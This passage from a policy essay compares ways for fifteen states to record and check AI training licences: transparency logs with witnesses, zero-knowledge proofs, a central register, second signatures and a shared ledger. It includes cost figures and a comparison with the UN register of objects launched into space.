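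Log operators can misuse dummy entries too. Eskandarian and colleagues describe an operator that places a dummy on either side of a missing entry and refuses to show the dummies to an auditor who needs them as evidence. Monitors that regularly download the whole log would notice the refusal. The licence log's operator should therefore have to supply every commitment to everyone who may use the log.

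### Proving that a hidden licence follows the rules

With a zero-knowledge proof, even the reviewers wouldn't have to see some of the fields. For L₆, A would have to prove that it knows a licence and a salt such that:

- together they hash to K₆
- the ceiling is within A's limit
- the site is on the states' list
- a recognised evaluator has signed a report that D passed.

A couldn't produce this proof for L₆, because D has no such report.

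Nobody appears to have built such a proof for training licences, but Eskandarian and colleagues built most of a related one for CT. It lets a browser show that a log omitted a certificate without revealing which one. The browser proves that the certificate's timestamp falls between those of two adjacent log entries. If the operator must keep entries in chronological order, the certificate should have been between them. On an ordinary laptop, the proof takes about five seconds to create and just over two seconds to check, and it is about 333 kilobytes long. A licence proof would have more to cover, but A would need only about seven a year, so even an hour for each would be acceptable.

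These proofs work only for rules that a computer can check. If a careless evaluator signs a poor report, or one about the wrong model, the proof still succeeds. A covert licence also passes if A controls the evaluator. A limit on D's total computation would be harder to enforce, because the proof would have to link D's licences to each other without naming D.

Secrecy also makes it harder to follow up a suspicion. Eskandarian and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that a certificate is missing but gives people little information to investigate with. They offer a weaker version that also reveals the missing certificate's hash, so that other browsers can reject the certificate. With licences, whom the states can blame also depends on what the log reveals, so hiding L₆ would protect A as well as D. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore best for a few sensitive numbers in a licence that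 reviewers can otherwise read.

### Checking a licence without naming the customer

When P asks the log's operator for an inclusion proof for L₆, it has to say which entry it means, so the operator learns that P is probably about to work for D. Even if the log holds only commitments, someone who knows that A submitted this commitment for D can link the request to D. A dishonest operator would also learn which provider to deceive with a split view.

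If D attaches the proof to its licence, as suggested earlier, P doesn't have to ask for it. The operator already gave A that proof when adding the entry, so nobody learns anything new.

P could still reveal information in smaller ways. If D's proof leads to the tree head for eight entries and the log now has eleven, P might ask for a consistency proof from eight to eleven. With so few licences, that request strongly suggests that P's customer got its licence when the log had eight entries. Asking whether entry 5 is on the list of withdrawn licences also reveals which licence P is interested in.

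P can avoid both problems by downloading everything. The commitments for 200 licences take 6,400 bytes, and a year of weekly real and dummy entries from every issuer takes about 25 kilobytes. P can then rebuild the tree, work out any proof and check the full list of withdrawals on its own computer. It should download everything every day, whether or not it has a new customer, so that the timing reveals nothing either.

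P's later reports for audits will still name D. P should send them over an encrypted connection, and only to states already entitled to read L₆.

### Military and classified runs

A state that accepts these rules for companies may still refuse to log its armed forces' training runs. Even a cryptographic commitment in the log would reveal to an adversary that the run exists, and dummy entries wouldn't help because reviewers from other states would have to open them. But if the agreement exempted military runs, A could call D's run a defence project and give the same explanation to inspectors who found an unlogged run.

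In the 2017 email discussion *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*, Eric Mill of the US General Services Administration reported that his agency and the Defense Department were planning a new publicly trusted web certificate authority. They intended to log every certificate it issued and weren't asking for redaction. Mill argued that relying on secret server names for protection was dangerous. This example is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about military AI, because a server's name reveals much less than the scale and timing of a weapons programme.

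The web's treatment of private certificate authorities is a better model. Their certificates don't have to be in a public log, but outsiders' browsers don't accept them. The states could likewise bar foreign providers from accepting licences for exempt runs. A could then train a classified model only in its own government's data centres. P, in state B, would have to refuse D's unlogged licence whatever A called it. Each state would be responsible for its own secret runs, and no other state would unknowingly help with them.

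States without large data centres of their own would object, because their armed forces would have to log their runs or do without foreign chips. Allies that share military computing would object too, and might demand an exception for each other. That would reopen the gap among the states most likely to cover for one another.

The rule also doesn't restrict what A does at home. A could move D's run to a military site with 3,200 chips and finish it in 90 days. A limit on the number of exempt chips would slow the run but not prevent it, since 1,600 chips could do the same work in 180 days. The states could ask A for a zero-knowledge proof that each classified run stays below a ceiling, but A itself would supply the figures for the proof. Foreign inspectors would have to count the chips and read the power meters at military sites to check those figures, and the states that wanted the exemption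 would be the least likely to let them in.

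## Would a simpler register, joint signatures or a shared ledger do better?

CT needs Merkle trees because the web's certificate authorities sign tens of millions of certificates a day. The fifteen states' 200 or so training licences, at 10 kilobytes each, would fit in a 2-megabyte file, and every state and provider could keep a copy. The number of licences may be even smaller. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects international rules to focus on five to ten very large companies and notes that a company can do a frontier run only once or twice a year. That would mean 5 to 20 licences a year.

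With so few entries, the states could manage without a tree:

1. One state acts as secretary and sends each day's new licences to the other fourteen.
2. Every state adds them to the end of its own copy of the file.
3. Each state hashes the whole file and signs the hash, the number of entries and the date.
4. Provider P accepts a licence only if it is in a file whose hash at least ten states have signed.

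The Tor anonymity network has long worked in a similar way. Syta and colleagues write that Tor's software accepts a list of relays only if a majority of nine directory servers have signed it. They doubt that nine servers are enough to withstand attacks by powerful states.

Suppose state A persuades the secretary to replace L₆, developer D's improper licence, with a harmless one. State C compares the new file with yesterday's and sees that the sixth entry has changed. It can prove this to anyone by producing both files and the signatures on their hashes. Most of the log's other protections survive too:

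| Protection | With countersigned full copies | What a Merkle tree adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can secretly change or remove an entry | Yes, readers compare today's file with an earlier one | Readers can check without keeping the file |
| Everyone sees the same entries | Yes, if readers insist on ten signatures | Nothing |
| A backdated licence stands out | Yes, the signed copies show when it first appeared | Nothing |
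| P can check one licence | Yes, if P has the file or a list of commitments | P needs only a few hundred bytes |
| An unlogged run comes to light | No | Nothing |

The objection is therefore largely right. For 200 licences, independent copies and signatures provide the protection, and the tree only makes checking more convenient.

### When short proofs begin to matter

A reader with one gigabyte of storage could keep 100,000 full licences, or about 31 million commitments of 32 bytes each. States issuing 100 licences a year would take a thousand years to issue 100,000, whereas the web's certificate authorities, at ten million certificates a day, would issue that many in about 15 minutes.

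If a million people a day wanted to check that a model they used came from a licensed run, an ordinary web server could handle the load by sending each of them only the 200 commitments. This would take 6.4 gigabytes a day, compared with 2 terabytes for the full file. Inclusion proofs would reduce the 6.4 gigabytes to about 256 megabytes, plus the signatures.

Short proofs would become necessary if the states started licensing something much more common than training runs. Under some treaty proposals, for example, chips would need digital permits to keep working. If each of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips needed a new permit every week, the log would gain about a billion entries a year. A year's commitments alone would take 33 gigabytes, too much for a chip to store, while an inclusion proof would be only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

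The states could combine the two methods. Each would keep the plain file, calculate the tree's root from it and sign the root instead of the file's hash. They could then produce short proofs if they ever needed them. They would still have to choose who decides whether a licence counts.

### A central register

The simplest choice is a register kept by an international body. A sends L₆ to the body, whose staff record it, and P asks them whether L₆ is in the register.

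The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar scheme. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and providers would check the notification before granting access to large amounts of computing power. The board considers this technically feasible and says it could support a licensing system, but does not assess the political difficulties. Its brief does not represent the UN's position.

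If the staff only record licences, anyone allowed to read the register can see L₆, but the register doesn't stop it. If they also review the evidence and can refuse an entry, they can prevent D's run, but they can also block a proper one. In both cases P depends on the body's honesty, because its staff could delete L₆ or show P a different list. The board acknowledges that it can be hard to find an auditor all parties trust.

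Hicks points out that centralised systems are usually more efficient than decentralised ones, and suggests adding a decentralised check as a compromise. For training licences, the international body would keep the register and the states would countersign their own copies. This arrangement is almost the same as a single licence log with witnesses.

### How well do states report to a register?

For over sixty years, states have reported objects they launch into space to a public register kept by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). Under a convention in force since 1976, member states must keep national registries and send the UN basic details of each object, including its launch date, orbit and general function.

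The list is incomplete, and the missing share has recently grown. UNOOSA's web page for the register, *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, put the share of registered spacecraft at about 85 per cent in February 2026, down from the office's figure of about 88 per cent in July 2025. UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space*, a presentation from September 2025, gives a higher figure of about 91.5 per cent (19,928 of about 21,750 functional objects). The two sources may define the objects differently.

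Rapid growth in launches probably explains much of the fall. States registered a record 2,636 objects in 2025, according to a social media post by UNOOSA (2026). But Ex Terra's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026), using a trade association's figures, reports that the industry launched 4,434 satellites that year. Some of the 2025 registrations will have been for earlier launches.

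States also often register objects late. *Critical issues related to registration of space objects* (Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell, 2018) found that states usually register a satellite within one to two years of launch, and had registered some 140 objects ten or more years late. The convention asks for the details only "as soon as practicable". With a one-year delay, the other states would learn of L₆ nine months after D had finished its 90-day run.

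Few of the gaps look like deception. Jakhu and colleagues examined 326 older unregistered payloads and judged that states had probably left out 17 on purpose. They attributed 71 to oversights and 51 to confusion or disputes over which state or organisation was responsible. Most of the others came from states that had not yet joined in, took part irregularly or thought the rules didn't cover the object. According to the United Nations Secretariat's *Registration of large constellations and megaconstellations* (2022), a state may also be unaware of what its own companies launch.

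States are least candid about military satellites. By 2018, none had described an object as having a military function, although Russia named its defence ministry as the user of some. The United States registered a photographic reconnaissance satellite as a craft for practical uses "such as weather or communications". Jakhu and colleagues conclude that the UN appears to have no power to question such entries. They could identify the gaps only because the US military and amateur astronomers track satellites independently. A training run inside a data centre is much harder to observe from outside than a satellite in orbit.

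If issuers reported 100 licences a year as completely as states now report spacecraft, about 15 would be missing. A captured issuer would make sure that L₆ was one of them. The register is weaker than the log because a satellite works just as well without an entry, whereas D can't start its run at an honest provider unless L₆ is in the log. The space industry has begun to add a similar check. Some launch companies now ask customers for documents showing that a state will register the satellite, according to the United Nations paper.

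The space register also shows the risk of relying on one office. In February 2026 its searchable index was offline because of changes to UNOOSA's computer systems. Five submissions, from China, Germany, Italy, Japan and Pakistan, were on the office's list of unfinished work both then and in July 2025. A similar backlog in training licences would delay legitimate training runs by seven months.

### A second signature

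Under the third design, a licence is valid only if a second authority, in another country, has also signed it. P checks two signatures instead of one, and A can no longer license D alone. A thief would need to steal two keys. The second authority could also catch A's careless mistakes, provided it reads the evaluator's report and doesn't just trust A's summary.

The agreement should assign the second authority at random, so that A can't pick an ally. Suppose three of the other fourteen states would sign anything A asked them to. Suppose also that each state refuses 5 per cent of proper licences, out of caution or rivalry, and that these refusals are independent. Requiring more signatures then reduces one risk and increases the other:

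| Extra signatures required | Chance that A's allies supply all of them | Proper licences blocked, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 5 |
| 2 | 3% | 10 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 14 |

With a log, state A can still issue a valid licence with only its own signature, and other states can only object afterwards. If licences required a second signature, A would need another state's permission to issue one. Many governments that would accept scrutiny of their licences would refuse to let a rival decide whether their leading developer may train a model.

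The case for prevention is stronger for AI training than for websites. A browser maker can end the harm from a false certificate by blocking it, but a state that discovers L₆ after the run can't undo the training. Syta and colleagues observe that monitoring detects misbehaviour only after it happens, which puts victims in a race with the attacker. Hicks makes the broader point that information about a bad outcome doesn't prevent it.

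A second signature can't replace the log, though. If A and the second authority were both corrupt, they could license D without any other state knowing. With the log, the other thirteen states would still have a chance to notice.

States could also split a single signing key, so that several had to cooperate to produce a signature. Syta and colleagues found that the resources needed for a classic version of this method rise steeply beyond about 16 participants, so fifteen states would be close to the limit. A combined signature also doesn't normally reveal which states took part, so it would be harder to hold them responsible. With only two or three signers, separate signatures are simpler and provide better evidence.

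### A ledger that states must agree on

The fourth design replaces the log operator with computers run by each state. Each computer keeps its own copy of the record, and they follow a common procedure to agree on the next entry. A blockchain is a ledger of this kind that links its blocks of entries in a hash chain. With fifteen states, an entry might count once ten have voted for it. As with ten witnesses, four corrupt states couldn't get two conflicting entries accepted.

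Brorsson and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that a blockchain provides. Consistency means that everyone has the same list, and guaranteed delivery means that everyone receives each update on time. They argue that consistency is enough for the keys used in messaging apps, because a user who can't confirm it can stop. P could likewise refuse to start D's run. But C also needs guaranteed delivery, because it can't object to a licence it hasn't received.

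This argument for the ledger is not strong. If a log's ten witnesses download every licence before signing and at most four are corrupt, at least six honest states already have L₆. The ledger's main advantage is that no operator can delay or refuse an entry.

Brorsson and colleagues consider blockchains unrealistic for large messaging apps because of the cost to users, and report that no existing system for checking messaging keys used one. Cost would not be a problem for fifteen governments recording about two licences a week, and they could hold the votes by email.

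It matters more what the states vote on. If they only check that A's signature is genuine and the entry is in the right format, they will approve L₆, and the ledger will expose it just as a log would. If they vote on whether D deserves the licence, they can prevent the run, but any six of them can then block a proper licence. Six witnesses can also stop a log, but each tree head covers all the entries, so they would hold up everyone's new licences, including their own. In a ledger with a separate vote on each licence, six states could block one developer without holding up their own licences.

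| Design | What happens to L₆ | Who can block a proper licence | What P has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central register | Exposed, or prevented if the staff review it | The body's staff, or a host government that controls them | The body |
| Licence log with witnesses | Exposed | The operator, or six witnesses who stop the whole log | That at most four states are corrupt |
| Second signature | Prevented, if the second authority is honest and careful | The second authority alone | At least one of the two authorities |
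| Shared ledger | Exposed, or prevented if the states vote on its merits | Six states, one licence at a time | That at most four states are corrupt |

### If five states leave

Suppose an alliance of five states withdraws from the agreement.

A central register keeps working for the other ten unless one of the five hosts it. The ten may then lose access to its staff and servers and have to rebuild the list from whatever copies they hold.

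If five of the fifteen states leave, a log that requires ten witnesses can continue only if all ten remaining states sign every tree head, so a single broken server stops it. A log that requires eleven stops at once. The remaining states could lower the requirement to seven, but four corrupt states could then split the log, and any four could stop it by refusing to sign. A ledger that requires ten votes has the same problem and the same remedy. Both the states that leave and those that remain might claim to be running the original record, so the agreement should say that only a group with at least eight of the original fifteen members may continue it. Each state would still have every licence issued before the five left.

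With second signatures, the pool of possible signers would shrink from fourteen to nine. If A's three allies stayed, the chance of drawing one of them would rise from 21 to 33 per cent. The agreement would also have to say whether licences that a departing state had already countersigned remained valid.

None of the four designs restricts what the five do in their own data centres after they leave. Belfield proposes deterring withdrawal through a separate agreement, under which only countries that comply with international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The five would keep the chips they already had, so the pressure on them would be weak at first and increase as those chips became outdated.

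### Waiting instead of asking permission

The seven-day waiting period, which two of the three reviewing states can extend to day 22, gives a log some of the preventive power of a second signature. But if a state does nothing, the licence goes through after the waiting period, whereas a missing signature would block it. A slow or understaffed reviewer therefore can't hold up an honest developer by accident, but it may miss L₆.

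The direct cost to developers depends on whether they have already rented their chips. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving D's 3,200 chips idle for a week would cost about $1.1 million, or 8 per cent of the cost of its 90-day run. For a run on 100,000 chips, an idle week would cost about $34 million. Developers that apply early enough avoid this cost. A company that trains one or two such models a year would wait a total of 7 to 14 days.

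A drawback of applying early is that D must settle the size and dates of the run sooner and the reviewing states learn its plans sooner. Training also rarely goes exactly to plan, so a licence could cover restarts within the same ceiling and dates to avoid a new wait after every failed attempt. To raise the ceiling, D would have to apply at least a week before reaching the old one.

Objections are harder to plan for. If two reviewers objected on day 4 and the states then cleared the licence on day 22, D's chips would have stood idle for two weeks, at a cost of about $2.2 million. If this happened to five of 100 similar licences a year, the total would be about $11 million, or 0.8 per cent of what all 100 runs cost. That is modest for the industry, but the five developers would bear all of it. The agreement could make the objecting states pay when an objection fails. This would discourage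 careless objections, though a government might still be willing to pay its share of $2.2 million to delay a competitor by two weeks.

A 22-day wait for everyone would at least let developers book their chips for day 22, so none sat idle. For training runs that last months, the shorter wait with a right to object seems better, since most developers would never face an objection.

The states could reserve extra signatures for the largest runs, where a mistake might do the most harm. If ten of the 100 licences issued each year needed two extra signatures from randomly chosen states, the 5 per cent refusal rate would block about one proper licence a year. D could then appeal, and ten of the fifteen states could vote to override the refusal.
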